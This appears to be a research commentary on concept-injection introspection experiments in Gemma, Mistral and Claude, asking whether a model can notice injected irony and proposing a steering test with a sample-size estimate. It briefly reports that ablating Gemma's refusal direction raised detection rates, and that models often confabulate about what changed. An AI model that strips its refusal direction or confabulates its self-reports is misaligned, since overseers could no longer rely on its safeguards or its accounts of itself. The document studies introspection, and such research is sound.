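Irony was one of the 500 concepts injected into Gemma in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Gemma did not report it in any of 100 trials, so its true rate of reporting irony is probably below about 3 per cent. It reported garlic in every trial and trees in 97 per cent. In a published reply from the irony trials, Gemma denied detecting any thought, then wrote that the question made it feel "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". The researchers take this as a sign that the injection influenced the reply without the model recognising it.

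If they are right, irony can affect what a model writes even when the model's self-report doesn't mention the effect. But the single reply is weak support, because asking a model whether it notices its own thoughts could prompt that remark without any injection.

Gemma never reported irony or 62 other concepts. These included concrete ones such as silk and pillows as well as abstract ones such as karma and scepticism, so abstractness can't fully explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

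A more serious problem is that the irony vector probably represents irony as a topic, because the researchers computed it from the request "Tell me about irony". The result therefore shows that Gemma failed to notice an injected topic. To test whether a model notices that it is being ironic, researchers would need a vector computed from ironic and sincere uses of the same sentences.

The paper's account of how detection works suggests that tone might be detectable. Some of Gemma's features push it to answer "no" by default. When the model reports an injection, the injection has first activated many other features, which weaken these. When the researchers restored the normal activity of 200 of the "no" features, reports of injected concepts fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also found several directions that could trigger a report, one of which seemed to contrast casual with formal language.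 If that label is right, the model can sometimes detect a change related to style.

Training may also hide some of what a model can report. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate at a lower injection strength from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The paper doesn't give a separate result for irony after this change, so Gemma's zero for irony may not be the limit of what it could report.

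### Noticing something odd

Critics have proposed simpler explanations for these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test by Godet in which steering a Mistral model made it more likely to answer "yes" even to questions like "Does 1 + 1 = 3?" Godet later found that the model could still detect injections at above-chance rates in a task without yes-or-no answers. The paper also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect that something has changed but often make up an answer about what it was.

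According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Singh and others argue that the results so far are consistent with a general anomaly detector. The study replies that detecting an internal change can still count as introspection, as long as the model's report depends on the change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer.

The objection matters for humour whichever side is right about the word "introspection". An anomaly detector could pick up an injected thought about garlic in a conversation about experiments because the thought is out of place there, but it would not pick up a joke that a user had asked for. So a model could detect every injection and still not know when it is joking in ordinary use.

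The same study mentions work by Gurnee and others (2026) on which representations a model can put into words. It would be useful to establish whether these include a representation of the model's own tone before taking a failure to report that tone as evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Asking the model whether it meant it

Another of Lindsey's experiments is easier to adapt to irony. He wrote an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference in Claude's answers must have come from the activations.

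A tester could do this with a remark that works either way. Suppose a user writes that it has started to snow on the first day of a holiday, and the tester writes "Perfect timing" as the model's reply. The model then has to say whether it meant the remark sincerely or ironically. In some runs, the tester adds a direction for irony to the activations during the reply, and in others a random direction of the same strength. The tester stops adding it before asking the question, so that it can't act directly on the answer. The effect is

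effect = P("ironically" | irony direction) − P("ironically" | random direction)

If the true rates were 40 and 20 per cent, the tester would need about 80 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The tester should again derive the irony direction from ironic and sincere uses of the same sentences.

The injected direction could lead the model to call its own remark ironic without any monitoring, if it left traces that made the word "ironically" more likely in general. To check for this, the tester would also ask about a plainly sincere remark the user made earlier in the same conversation. If the model began to call that remark ironic too, the injection would only have primed the word. If the model changed its answer only about its own remark, it would be using information about its own state that isn't in the text.
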